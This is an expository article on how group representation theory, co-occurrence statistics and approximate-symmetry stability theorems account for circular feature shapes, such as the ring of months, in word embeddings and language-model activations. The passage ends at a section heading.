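# Explaining language-model features with approximate, partial and broken symmetries

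## Groups, representations and the feature shapes they are used to explain

Representation theory is a branch of mathematics that studies symmetries by writing them as matrices. Physicists have used it since the 1920s to classify the states of quantum systems. More recently, researchers have used it to study why a language model's internal vectors for the months lie on a circle.

Those internal numbers come in lists called vectors. In older systems such as word2vec, from 2013, each word has a single vector, its *embedding*, regardless of the sentence. A large language model also starts with embeddings, but changes them layer by layer based on the surrounding text. The vectors at a given layer are called *activations*. In both cases, a word is a point in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and we can ask what shape a set of related words forms.

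A *feature*, loosely, is something about the text that the vectors encode. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines it more precisely as a function that maps some of the possible inputs to vectors of one or more numbers. Much earlier work assumed that one number was always enough, so that each concept had its own direction in the space. Engels and colleagues count a feature as irreducibly multi-dimensional only if no rotation and shift of the axes splits it into two statistically independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might fail this test because they are independent, and "breed of dog" might fail because the breeds exclude one another.

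To look for irreducible features, Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. They grouped dictionary entries that point in similar directions, then rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a ring in calendar order. In Mistral 7B, the days and months also formed rings. The method had no information about calendars, which makes the finding hard to dismiss. Intervention experiments, covered in a later section, suggest that some models use the rings for calendar arithmetic. However, Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable shapes and could not tell whether their method had missed them or there were few to find.

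The weekdays also do not quite form a ring. In Llama-3.1-8B, they form seven clusters at the corners of a somewhat irregular heptagon, according to *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026). Engels and colleagues had noticed that "very early on Monday" lands a little towards Sunday, as if the circle represented continuous time. *Spokes, not a Ring* measured this effect with explicit clock times and found that the time of day moved a weekday by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. About 33,000 excerpts of ordinary web text did not fill the gaps between the clusters either. These results do not undermine the symmetry account, because the symmetry of seven days concerns only the seven points, not the arcs between them.

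### Twelve shifts

There are twelve operations of the form "move *k* months forward", with *k* from 0 to 11 and January following December. Doing one and then another is always equivalent to a single shift in the set. For example, moving five months forward and then nine is the same as moving two. Moving zero months changes nothing. Every shift can be undone by a shift in the set, as moving seven months forward undoes moving five. When three shifts are done in order, combining the first two first gives the same result as combining the last two first. A set of operations with these properties is a *group*, and this one is the cyclic group of order twelve.

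The same group describes shifts of the months and shifts of the hours on a clock face. An *action* connects the group to the month words by specifying where each shift sends each month. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) stress that for any two months, there is a shift that takes the first to the second, and only one. The group therefore doesn't single out any month, and January comes first only by convention.

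A *representation* assigns a matrix to each shift so that composing shifts corresponds to multiplying matrices. (Machine-learning papers also use the word for a model's internal vectors. Here it always has the mathematical sense.) One representation of the twelve shifts uses 12-by-12 matrices of zeros and ones that shuffle twelve coordinates round. A much smaller one uses rotations of a plane:

$$R(k)=\begin{pmatrix}\cos 30k^\circ & -\sin 30k^\circ\\ \sin 30k^\circ & \cos 30k^\circ\end{pmatrix}$$

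Adding months corresponds to adding angles. A rotation of 150 degrees represents moving five months forward, and a rotation of 270 degrees represents moving nine. Together they make 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60, so the combined rotation has the same matrix as moving two months forward.

The 12-by-12 representation contains smaller ones. For example, every shuffle leaves a vector with twelve equal entries unchanged, so the line through that vector is itself a representation. The rotating plane contains no smaller representation, because a 30-degree turn maps no line through the centre onto itself. A representation that contains no smaller one is called *irreducible*, or an *irrep* for short. Embeddings consist of real numbers, so the plane is irreducible here, although with complex numbers it would split into two one-dimensional irreps that are complex conjugates of each other.

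The complete list for the twelve shifts consists of a constant pattern, which no shift changes; five planes, which turn by 30, 60, 90, 120 and 150 degrees per month; and a pattern that flips sign each month. Their dimensions add up to twelve, the number of months. A pattern's *wavenumber* is the number of times it goes round in a year. In the plane with wavenumber 2, the months go round twice, so January and July fall on the same point.

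Suppose that moving every month one place forward has the same effect on the embeddings as multiplying them all by one fixed matrix that preserves distances. The powers of that matrix form a representation, which must split into pieces from the list. In one of the planes, rotating January's point eleven times by the same angle gives the other months, so the points are equally spaced on a circle. A real embedding uses several planes at once, each with its own radius. Storan and colleagues point out that the first three dimensions show a circle of wavenumber 1 with a ripple of wavenumber 2 on top, which is the saddle shape known in this literature as the "Pringle".

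A different group would have a different list. The symmetry of the 24 major and minor chords includes reflections as well as shifts, and its planes contain two interleaved circles, one of major chords and one of minor chords.

### From word counts to vectors

So far the fixed matrix is only a supposition. The reason to expect one lies in how often words keep each other's company.

Count how often two words occur near each other in a large body of text, and compare that with how often they would meet if their positions were independent. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, put the comparison into a table with a row and a column for every word, the *normalised co-occurrence matrix*, or M*:

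$$M^*_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}$$

Here P with two subscripts is the probability of finding words *i* and *j* together, and P with one subscript is a word's own frequency. The entry for a pair of words is 0 if they occur together exactly as often as expected by chance, 1 if they do so three times as often, and −2 if they never do. No entry can exceed 2.

An *eigenvector* of such a table can be pictured as a pattern that assigns one number to each word. Multiplying the table by a pattern gives each word a new number, which is the sum of all the words' old numbers weighted by the entries in that word's row. This usually changes the pattern's shape, but it only stretches or shrinks an eigenvector, by a factor called its *eigenvalue*. A pattern that is high for "ski" and "December" and low for "beach" and "August" should be close to an eigenvector, since wintry words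 tend to appear with other wintry words. *Principal components* describe a cloud of points: the first is the direction in which the cloud spreads most, the second is the direction of greatest spread at right angles to the first, and so on.

Word2vec brings the two notions together. Training pushes the vectors of words that often meet towards each other and drives unrelated words apart. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, replaced the quantity that word2vec minimises with a simpler approximation that behaves almost identically in practice, and solved it exactly. In essence, training looks for a matrix W, with one row per word, that makes

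$$\lVert WW^{\top}-M^*\rVert^2$$

as small as possible. The entries of WWᵀ are the dot products of pairs of word vectors, so the vectors are under pressure to reproduce the table. With a few hundred dimensions for 25,000 words they cannot reproduce all of it. A standard theorem of linear algebra settles what to keep: the error is smallest if W retains the patterns with the largest positive eigenvalues and drops the rest. Up to a rotation of the whole space, each coordinate of the embedding is therefore one leading eigenvector of M*, multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. According to *Closed-Form Training Dynamics*, the models pick up these directions one at a time as training goes on.

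If the entry for two months depends only on how far apart they are, then shifting all the months forward by the same amount leaves their part of the table unchanged. Because of this symmetry, shifting an eigenvector of that part gives an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. The eigenvectors that share an eigenvalue therefore span a space that the shifts map into itself, which makes it a representation of the group. This argument is the basis of the theorem that derives circles from co-occurrence, which the next section states in full.

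All of this concerns word embeddings. Storan and colleagues concede that applying the theorems to a large language model's activations rests on observation, not proof, but Karkada and colleagues (2026) found the predicted shapes in Google's Gemma 2 2B as well as in word vectors. Theory has also moved somewhat closer to large language models. Levy and Goldberg linked word2vec to a quantity closely related to M* in 2014, and *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) analyzes next-word prediction, the task on which language models are trained, in a similar way. In that analysis, too, concepts emerge as principal components of the training statistics.

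### Four ways to fall short

No family of words meets the condition exactly, and real families miss it in four quite different ways.

In the mildest departure from exact symmetry, numbers that should be equal are only roughly equal. The calendar itself is only roughly symmetric, since "one month later" means 28 days in an ordinary February and 31 in March. Exact symmetry would give the two dimensions of the months' main circle the same eigenvalue. In text8, a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia, Storan and colleagues found eigenvalues of 2.17 and 1.59. The square roots of these values give the circle's relative length and width, so it is about 17 per cent longer than it is wide. In Llama, the angles between consecutive weekdays range from 44 to 60 degrees, whereas seven equal steps would each be 51.4 degrees.

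Other transformations are *partial symmetries*, which apply to only some members of a family. In a family of years from 1700 to 2020, "ten years later" takes 1850 to 1860 but has no result for 2015. Treating the years as a cycle would wrongly make 2020 the neighbour of 1700. Their embeddings trace an open curve, and Karkada and colleagues had to derive a separate prediction for this case, using waves that do not fit a whole number of times into the range.

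Some operations cannot be reversed. Rounding to the nearest ten turns both 47 and 52 into 50, so the original number cannot be recovered from the result. Replacing a date with its month loses information in the same way. This is a more basic problem than a few missing cases at the edge, because every element of a group must have an inverse. No group could therefore describe a model's rounding, however accurately the model followed the rule.

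Finally, some words are much more frequent than others. In text8 most months occur around three thousand times each, but "may" occurs 19,115 times, mostly as the verb. When Storan and colleagues kept only the 3,129 occurrences that looked like dates, the cosine between predicted and actual month vectors rose from 0.90 to 0.96 (a cosine of 1 would mean that they point the same way). M* already divides by each word's frequency, so high frequency alone need not disrupt the symmetry. The disruption comes when the extra occurrences appear among different words. This also happens with the years of the two world wars, even though they have no second meaning. Wikipedia contains so much about them that they form kinks in an otherwise smooth curve.

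### Explicit and spontaneous breaking

The shape of a lopsided circle is not enough to determine what made it lopsided. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Symmetry and Symmetry Breaking* (2003) defines symmetry as invariance under a specified group of transformations. For a language model, one can ask separately whether the data is invariant and whether the solution that training reaches is invariant. Physicists have long distinguished the corresponding cases, and Castellani and Dardashti treat each separately in *Symmetry Breaking*.

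In *explicit* breaking, the data themselves favour some members of the family. The verb "may" and the war years are examples, and anyone can find them by counting words, without inspecting a model.

In *spontaneous* symmetry breaking, the data are symmetric but the solution is not. For example, a pencil balanced on its point can fall equally well in any direction, but it must fall in one. Something similar can happen in embeddings. Suppose the month statistics are perfectly symmetric, and an embedding has one dimension left to fill when the next two eigenvalues are equal and belong to one plane. The embedding can include only one line from that plane. Every line through the centre is equally good, so the random initialization determines which one it includes. Months near the ends of that line get long vectors and months near its middle get vectors close to zero, even though the statistics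 favour none of the twelve.

Spontaneous symmetry breaking is consistent with the principle, published by Pierre Curie in 1894, that the symmetries of causes must reappear in their effects, because the symmetry reappears in the whole set of possible outcomes, though not in any single one. This suggests testing which kind of break a model has by retraining it with a different random seed. An explicit break should fall on the same months as before, while a spontaneous one can fall on different months. This test is impractical for a large model that has been trained only once, and the next best option is to count the words in its training data, if those data are available.

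### What a looser theory must still forbid

Exact symmetry is a strong hypothesis because it rules out most possible tables. The months' part of M* is the same above and below the diagonal, which leaves 78 entries that could all differ. If only the separation between months matters, seven numbers determine them all, one for each distance from zero to six months. Finding a nearly symmetric table is therefore informative.

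Each of the four departures restores some of that freedom. If they restore enough, the hypothesis no longer rules anything out, because *any* table of 78 numbers is the sum of a symmetric table and a remainder. Averaging the entries that should be equal gives the symmetric table, and whatever is left over can be called "breaking". General relativity is a well-known precedent in physics. Einstein built it on the requirement that its laws keep their form under any smooth change of coordinates, but it later became clear that this requirement restricts a theory only when combined with further conditions.

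Each extension of symmetry in the following sections should be judged by what it still rules out. Anyone who explains a feature by an imperfect symmetry should be able to say, before looking at the model, which departures from exact symmetry are allowed and how large they can be. For the twelve months, for example, they should be able to describe an arrangement that would prove the explanation wrong.

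## Stating the exact prediction and scoring how far the data fall short

For the months, the exact hypothesis is that the entry of M* for two months depends only on how far apart they are, counting the shorter way round the year. Karkada and colleagues state it as a condition on frequencies. The probability of finding two months together must equal the product of their separate probabilities times a factor that depends only on the separation. M* then depends only on that factor, and the *kernel*, C, gives its entry for each separation. With twelve months, C has seven values, C(0) to C(6), where C(0) reflects how often a month's name appears near another copy of itself.

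### Why separation alone gives sines and cosines

Under this hypothesis, January's row of the table runs from C(0) for January to C(6) for July, then back to C(1) for December. Each later row is the row above it moved one place to the right, with the last number wrapping round to the front. A table with this pattern is called *circulant*, and its eigenvectors are the same whatever the values of the seven numbers.

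To see why, number the months from 0 to 11 and give month *m* the value cos(30*km*°), a wave that goes round *k* times a year. Multiplying the table by this pattern gives month *m* a weighted sum over all the months, which can be sorted by how many months ahead, *d*, each one lies:

$$\sum_{d=0}^{11} C(d)\cos\big(30k(m+d)^\circ\big)=\cos(30km^\circ)\sum_{d=0}^{11} C(d)\cos(30kd^\circ)-\sin(30km^\circ)\sum_{d=0}^{11} C(d)\sin(30kd^\circ)$$

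Eleven months ahead is one month behind, so C(11) is the same number as C(1), C(10) the same as C(2), and so on. The sines for equal steps forwards and backwards have opposite signs, and the last sum therefore cancels to zero. What remains is the old value of month *m* times a number that is the same for every month:

$$\lambda_k=C(0)+2C(1)\cos 30k^\circ+2C(2)\cos 60k^\circ+\dots+2C(5)\cos 150k^\circ+C(6)\cos 180k^\circ$$

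The cosine wave is therefore an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ*ₖ*. The sine wave of the same wavenumber is another, with the same eigenvalue. Wavenumbers 1 to 5 supply ten eigenvectors in this way, and the constant pattern and the alternating one complete the twelve. Since each embedding coordinate is a unit-length eigenvector times the square root of its eigenvalue, month *m* has the coordinates

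$$\sqrt{\lambda_k/6}\;\big(\cos 30km^\circ,\ \sin 30km^\circ\big)$$

in the plane with wavenumber *k*. The points lie on a circle, not an ellipse, because the two eigenvalues are equal. This is the one-dimensional case of Karkada and colleagues' Proposition 1, which covers periodic grids in any number of dimensions.

The proof assumes that the embedding has enough dimensions for the dot products of the month vectors to reproduce the months' part of M* exactly. Practical embeddings have far fewer. Karkada and colleagues tested how much this matters by taking a table for 25,000 words of Wikipedia, setting every month–month entry to zero, and keeping only 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in calendar order because other seasonal words supplied the missing information. A table of just the months and ten such words was enough to recover the order, whereas the number words from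 "one" to "seventeen" did not help. The months' own entries are therefore convenient for testing the symmetry, but the symmetry also comes from entries involving other words.

Negative eigenvalues are a further complication because the square root needs a positive λ*ₖ*. A model with one vector per word drops patterns with negative eigenvalues. Word2vec can keep them because it trains a second set of vectors for words in their role as context, and the absolute value of each eigenvalue sets the pattern's radius. About half of the Wikipedia table's eigenvalues are negative. Karkada and colleagues say this is why their theory usually predicts the wrong overall size for a shape, although it gets the wavenumbers and relative sizes right.

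Their Corollary 2 makes a bolder prediction by fixing the form of the kernel. Suppose that co-occurrence decays exponentially with separation. Measured so that a year has length 2, the kernel is

$$C(x)=\sum_{n} e^{-|x+2n|/\sigma}$$

where the sum over all whole numbers *n* is needed because a mention of April and January may concern this January, the next one or last year's. If the year is finely divided, the radius of the circle with wavenumber *k* is then proportional to

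$$a_k=\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2\pi^2k^2}}$$

The prediction now has one adjustable number, σ, instead of seven. It requires the radii to shrink as *k* grows and the first circle to be less than twice as wide as the second. The exponential matched the month counts from the full English Wikipedia well except at separation zero. A misfit there adds the same amount to every eigenvalue, which changes the ratios of the radii but not the eigenvectors or their order. When Karkada and colleagues merged phrases such as "January 1" into single words, the 365 dates also followed the predicted curves.

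### The same argument for any finite group

The derivation relied on the addition formula for cosines. For a general group, the defining property of a representation, ρ(*gk*) = ρ(*g*)ρ(*k*), replaces this formula. Storan and colleagues use it to extend the result to any finite group with exactly one element taking each word to each other word.

Pick a starting word and label every word by the group element that reaches it from there. Moving words *g* and *h* by the same element *a* changes their labels to *ag* and *ah* but leaves the product *g*⁻¹*h* as it was, and any two pairs with the same product are related by such a move. Invariance therefore means that the entry for words *g* and *h* depends only on *g*⁻¹*h*. For an irrep ρ, substituting *h* = *gk* gives

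$$\sum_h C(g^{-1}h)\,\rho(h)=\sum_k C(k)\,\rho(gk)=\rho(g)\,\widehat C(\rho),\qquad \widehat C(\rho)=\sum_k C(k)\,\rho(k)$$

The matrix Ĉ(ρ) takes the place of the single number λ*ₖ*. It has as many rows as ρ has dimensions, *d*, and a suitable choice of axes makes it diagonal, with eigenvalues λ⁽¹⁾ to λ⁽*ᵈ*⁾. With those axes, every entry in column *s* of ρ(*g*), read as a pattern over the words *g*, is an eigenvector of M* with eigenvalue λ⁽*ˢ*⁾. Storan and colleagues' Theorem 4.1 follows. If there are *n* words, the coordinates of word *g* are

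$$\sqrt{\frac{\lambda^{(s)}\,d}{n}}\;\rho(g)_{as}$$

for each irrep other than the constant one, each row *a* and each column *s*, starting from the largest positive eigenvalue. The theorem fixes them only up to a rotation, and any complex patterns have to be recombined into real ones. The constant irrep is missing because the theorem concerns centred embeddings, from which one has subtracted the family's average vector. Under exact symmetry, centring removes that one pattern and changes no other.

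The *d* rows of a column share an eigenvalue, so the sizes of the sets of equal eigenvalues hint at the group. The months should have five pairs of equal eigenvalues, each from two conjugate irreps, and one unpaired eigenvalue. For points on a sphere, which Storan and colleagues treat in a companion theorem, the sets should have sizes 3, 5, 7 and so on. In non-commutative groups, Ĉ(ρ) can have several different eigenvalues, and symmetry then determines less. For the 24 chords, for example, symmetry requires the major and minor circles to have the same radius but does not determine the angle between them.

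### Scoring the months

Real tables are never exactly invariant, and the first step in scoring one is to find the invariant table closest to it. For a group with |G| elements, that is

$$\Pi M^*_{xy}=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g} M^*_{gx,\,gy}$$

This is the *invariant part*: each entry becomes the average of all the entries that symmetry says should equal it. For the months there are seven such averages, and they are the best estimate of the kernel. The score is the share of the table's variance that they explain,

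$$R^2=\frac{\sum_c n_c\,(\overline{M}_c-\overline{M})^2}{\sum_{x,y}(M^*_{xy}-\overline{M})^2}$$

where class *c* contains *n*₍*c*₎ entries with average M̄₍*c*₎, and M̄ is the average of the whole table. Exact symmetry gives 1.

Storan and colleagues applied this to text8, counting two words as co-occurring if they were at most 16 words apart and giving closer pairs more weight. When they counted "may" only where it looked like a date, R² was 0.87. If the order of the months didn't matter, we would expect the averages for separations of one to six months to explain less than a tenth of the variation among pairs of different months.

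However, the diagonal can inflate this score. Shuffling the labels moves the entries for pairs of different months, but each month's entry with itself stays on the diagonal. A table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has an R² of 1 in any order, so it contains no evidence about the calendar. R² therefore means little until one compares it with the R² values from shuffled labels, a comparison known as a *permutation null*.

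The eigenvectors do not have this weakness, because adding a constant to the whole diagonal leaves them unchanged. An eigenvector scaled to length 1 can be split into parts with wavenumbers 1 to 6, whose squared lengths add up to 1. Its *purity* is the largest of these squared lengths. For random directions, purity averages about 0.4. This is higher than the roughly one sixth of a random direction's squared length that lies in any given plane, because purity is the largest of six shares.

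In text8 the two leading eigenvectors have wavenumber 1, with purities of 0.99 and 0.86, and the next two have wavenumber 2, with purities of 0.92 and 0.88. A random direction would reach 0.86 less than once in a thousand tries. The eigenvalues fit less well. They should be equal within each pair, but they are 2.17 and 1.59 in the first pair and 0.88 and 0.76 in the second. Unequal eigenvalues stretch a circle into an ellipse, and the second circle is about 8 per cent longer than it is wide. Impure eigenvectors instead move individual months out of place. The median step from one month to the next is 31 degrees in the first plane and 66 in the second, against predictions of 30 and 60.

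Finally, one can compare the predicted and measured vectors directly. Storan and colleagues calculated positions from the averaged kernel, then rotated or reflected each predicted plane to fit the measured one as closely as possible. Over the first four dimensions, the cosine between a month's predicted and measured vectors averaged 0.96. Because the fitting raises the cosine even when the prediction is wrong, the value expected by chance is well above zero. Across 500 shuffles of the month labels, the average was 0.35, and 95 per cent of shuffles gave values below 0.53.

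R², purity and cosine are not independent confirmations, because they all describe one table of counts. Storan and colleagues computed the "measured" vectors directly from M* instead of training word2vec. In a separate test on a language model, they replaced M* with the table of dot products between the model's centred activations and averaged that in the same way.

Sampling error also accounts for part of any shortfall. Each month occurs only about 3,000 times in text8, and even a perfectly symmetric source would give slightly uneven counts. Storan and colleagues estimated the error by cutting text8 into 40 consecutive segments, then drawing 40 segments at random with replacement, 300 times. This shows how much an eigenvalue might change with a different sample. It is less useful for judging whether two eigenvalues are equal, because noise always makes the estimates of two equal eigenvalues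 differ.

A better test is to simulate data that are symmetric by construction, as Storan and colleagues did for 39 stars and constellations named in four old stargazing guides. Their exact hypothesis was that co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two objects in the sky. The average cosine between predicted and measured vectors was 0.55. When they drew random counts from the fitted kernel, nine in ten of the simulated tables scored between 0.27 and 0.56, so with only 131,000 words of text, even exactly symmetric data would rarely have scored higher. The same simulation for the months would show how much of the missing 13 per cent of variance is a real departure from symmetry.

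### What the symmetry leaves open

The seven numbers in the kernel and the seven eigenvalues λ₀ to λ₆ determine each other, and any seven eigenvalues belong to some circulant table. Symmetry alone therefore does not predict that the months form a ring, because the order of the irreps by eigenvalue depends on the kernel. If each month appeared mainly with itself and the month half a year away, the even wavenumbers would have the largest eigenvalues, and January and July would share a point. The ring also depends on neighbouring months appearing together most often in text, which makes λ₁ the largest eigenvalue.

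The learner then selects among them, and not every learner takes the highest-ranked. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders, networks that compress their input into fewer numbers and then rebuild it, on artificial data with the symmetry of the months. Each example consists of twelve features that are either on or off. They made each example by choosing a point in the year, adding a little noise, and switching each feature on with a probability that falls with the feature's distance from that point. The network has a vector for each feature and compresses an example by adding up the vectors of the features that are on. To rebuild a feature, it takes the dot product of this sum with the feature's own vector and adds a constant. One version of the network outputs the result directly, while the other first applies a ReLU, which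 replaces negative numbers with zero.

The network without a ReLU behaved much like a word-embedding model and kept the leading principal components at every width (the number of dimensions each example is compressed into). The ReLU network also produced the circle at widths below 6, but from width 6 to width 10 it arranged features in antipodal pairs, meaning two vectors that point in opposite directions. At width 12, each feature had its own axis.

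The reason is that features interfere with one another. When feature *j* is on, it adds the dot product of its vector and feature *i*'s vector to the reconstruction of feature *i*. On a circle, neighbouring features have positive dot products and tend to be on together, so this term usually improves the reconstruction. In an antipodal pair, the term is negative, and the ReLU removes it.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, works out the smallest case. Two independent features, each on with probability *p*, share one axis, with one at +1 and the other at −1. A ReLU decoder recovers both unless they are on together, when they cancel out and it misses both. The expected squared error is 2*p*², compared with *p* for giving the axis to one feature and dropping the other. When *p* is 5 per cent, these errors are 0.005 and 0.05. The best decoder without a ReLU explains at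 most half of either feature's variance. In the cyclic data, opposite features are the least likely to be on together, so pairing them causes the least error.

Both strategies also occur with real text. Prieto and colleagues trained ReLU autoencoders to record which of 10,000 common words appear in a stretch of Wikipedia. At width 1,000, the months formed a circle, and a decoder without a ReLU could recover them with an R² of 0.98. In wider networks, the month vectors approached right angles to one another, while the Roman numerals kept an ordered shape. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, pushes training toward arrangements in which correlated words share directions, because projecting *N* features onto *m* shared dimensions takes vectors whose squared lengths add up to only *m*, compared with about *N* for storing the features separately.

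### Circles, pairs and separate axes

It would be natural to say that the symmetry breaks when the circle gives way to pairs. But it need not. Put features 0 to 5 at +1 on six axes at right angles, and put feature *i* + 6 at −1 on the same axis as feature *i*. The table of dot products between the twelve vectors, their *Gram matrix*, has 1 on the diagonal, −1 at separation six and 0 everywhere else. Each entry depends only on separation, so the table is circulant, and the eigenvalue formula reduces to

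$$\lambda_k=1-\cos 180k^\circ=\begin{cases}2 & k\ \text{odd}\\ 0 & k\ \text{even}\end{cases}$$

The arrangement consists of three circles of equal size, with wavenumbers 1, 3 and 5, which together span the six dimensions. A single matrix still moves every feature one month forward. It maps each of the first five axes to the next, and the sixth to the reverse of the first. Applying it twelve times returns every feature to its starting position.

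Twelve separate axes are symmetric too. Their Gram matrix is the identity, so all the wavenumbers are present with equal eigenvalues. The invariance R² would be 1 for the circle, the pairs and the separate axes, but an analyst who looked only for a ring would wrongly conclude that the symmetry had failed at width 6.

The circle is better evidence for a *calendar* than the opposite pairs or the separate axes, because its Gram matrix depends on the order of the months. Reversing that order or choosing another starting month leaves the matrix unchanged, but other reorderings alter it. The Gram matrix of the pairs stays the same under any reordering that keeps partners together, so it shows which months are opposite but not which are adjacent. With separate axes, every order of the months fits equally well, and the permutation null shows this because the shuffled scores equal the original one.

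The pairs can still contradict the hypothesis. The only pairing that all twelve shifts preserve is between months half a year apart. A network that put January opposite June would therefore have broken the symmetry, as would one that gave some months longer vectors than others. Width 7 is a natural place to look for a break, since six pairs leave one dimension unused. A network that used it to give the two members of one pair their own axes would show spontaneous symmetry breaking, because it would represent those two months differently from the other ten even though the data favour none of them.

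## Deciding whether an exact symmetry lies close to an approximate one

The scores so far compare a table of numbers with its symmetric part. One can also examine the shifts themselves. Suppose an analyst fits a matrix *F*(*k*) for each *k* from 0 to 11 to move the months' vectors *k* places forward as closely as possible. If these matrices formed a representation, *F*(5)*F*(9) would equal *F*(2) exactly, but fitted matrices will be slightly off. They may still be close to a true representation, or the small errors may add up so that no true representation is close to them.

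Stanisław Ulam raised the general problem in 1940. In *Inverse and stability theorems for approximate representations of finite groups*, Gowers and Hatami (2015) ask whether a map between two groups that respects composition up to a small error must be close to a map that respects composition exactly. If so, mathematicians call the problem *stable*. In our case the map is *F*, an *approximate representation*, and the answer depends on the group and on how we measure the error.

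### Measuring the error

The *operator norm* of a matrix is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. The *normalised Hilbert–Schmidt norm* is an average instead:

$$\lVert A\rVert_{\mathrm{hs}}=\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i,j}|A_{ij}|^2\Big)^{1/2}$$

The averaged norm is the root-mean-square stretch over *n* perpendicular directions. Take two 100-by-100 rotation matrices that agree in 98 directions but send each vector in the other two to opposite vectors. Their difference has operator norm 2, the largest possible for two matrices that preserve lengths, but its averaged norm is only 0.28. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, a matrix that sent every vector in the month plane to the opposite of the correct result, but was correct elsewhere, would be only 0.044 from the right matrix in the averaged norm. An analyst should therefore average over only the few dimensions that the months occupy.

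The overall error of *F*, ε, is the largest norm of *F*(*j*)*F*(*k*) − *F*(*j* + *k*) over all pairs of shifts *j* and *k*, where *j* + *k* wraps around at the end of the year.

The theorems below also require every *F*(*k*) to be *unitary*, which for real matrices means that it preserves lengths and angles. Without this condition, perfect composition is no evidence of a calendar. Twelve vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly always linearly independent, so some matrix sends each month's vector to the next and the last to the first, however the vectors are arranged. The twelfth power of that matrix returns every vector to where it started. The same is true if we shuffle the months.

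### A rotation of 31 degrees

Let *F*(*k*) be a rotation of the plane by 31*k* degrees, for *k* from 0 to 11. A year of twelve steps adds up to 372 degrees, which overshoots a full turn by 12 degrees.

The product *F*(*j*)*F*(*k*) is a rotation by 31(*j* + *k*) degrees. If *j* + *k* is at most 11, this is exactly *F*(*j* + *k*). Otherwise the sum of the months is *j* + *k* − 12, and *F*(*j* + *k* − 12) is a rotation by 372 degrees less, which differs from the product by 12 degrees after a full turn is removed. Of the 144 pairs, 78 match exactly and 66 differ by 12 degrees.

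Two rotations that differ by an angle θ send each unit vector to points 2 sin(θ/2) apart. This distance is the same for every unit vector, so the two norms agree. For 12 degrees it is 0.209, which is ε. The exact representation that rotates by 30*k* degrees differs from *F*(*k*) by *k* degrees, which is at most 11 degrees, or a distance of 0.192.

The theorems are for cases where, unlike here, we can't see the exact representation. David Kazhdan proved in 1982 that there is always one near an approximate representation if the group is *amenable*, meaning that we can average over it in a way that no shift changes. All finite groups are amenable, and so are the integers. In Gowers and Hatami's statement of his theorem, an operator-norm error ε below 1/200 guarantees an exact representation of the same dimension within 2ε. *On Ulam stability* (Burger, Ozawa and Thom, 2010) gives a version that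 holds for errors up to 1/10, with a distance of at most ε + 120ε².

Neither version covers an error of 0.209. The second would cover a step of 30.4 degrees, whose error is 0.084, but it would only guarantee a distance of at most 0.93, or about 55 degrees, when the true distance is 4.4 degrees. A theorem that Grove, Karcher and Ruh published in 1974 does better in low dimensions. For *n*-by-*n* matrices, it allows an averaged error of up to π/(6√*n*), which is 0.370 in a plane, and guarantees a distance of at most 1.36 times the error. For the 31-degree rotation, that bound is 0.284, or about 16 degrees, and the true distance is 11 degrees. The theorem applies to any step between about 28.2 and 31.8 degrees.

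### The averaging argument

The proof that Burger and colleagues give is short, and it is also a recipe for finding the exact representation. In a true representation, undoing *j* months and then comparing with *j* + *k* months always gives the same answer, *F*(*k*), whichever *j* one starts from. In an approximate one the twelve answers differ slightly, so take their average:

$$F'(k)=\frac1{12}\sum_{j=0}^{11}F(j)^{-1}F(j+k)$$

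Each term is within ε of *F*(*k*) because multiplying by a unitary matrix does not change the size of an error. The average is therefore also within ε of *F*(*k*).

Now check how well the new matrices compose. Multiplying out the brackets gives, for any two shifts *a* and *b*,

$$\frac1{12}\sum_j\big(F(j{+}a)-F(j)F(a)\big)^{\top}\big(F(j{+}b)-F(j)F(b)\big)=F'(b{-}a)-F'(a)^{\top}F'(b)+\big(F'(a)-F(a)\big)^{\top}\big(F'(b)-F(b)\big)$$

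The left side is an average of products of two errors, so its norm is at most ε². The last term on the right is also a product of two small differences. The remaining term, which measures how far *F*′ is from composing exactly, therefore has norm at most 2ε², so averaging has cancelled the errors to first order.

The average of several rotations shrinks vectors slightly, so it is not itself a rotation. Setting all its stretching factors back to 1 makes it one, but adds a further error of order ε². Repeating the whole procedure makes the matrices converge to an exact representation, because each round roughly squares the error. An error that starts at a hundredth is of the order of a thousandth after one round, and falls much faster after that.

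In the 31-degree example, 12 − *k* of the twelve terms are rotations by 31*k* degrees and the other *k* are rotations by 31*k* − 12 degrees. These angles average exactly 30*k* degrees. Averaging the matrices instead gives almost the same result. After one round, every angle is within a hundredth of a degree of 30*k*, and the matrices shorten vectors by at most 0.6 per cent.

The argument needs an average over the whole group, and not every group has one. The free group on two operations, for example, does not. It contains every combination of the two operations and their inverses, and the operations satisfy no relation. Burger and colleagues describe Pascal Rolli's construction of approximate representations of this group, whose composition errors can be made as small as one likes while their distance to every exact representation stays close to 2. This problem never arises for concept families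 with finitely many members and reversible shifts.

### When the dimension has to change

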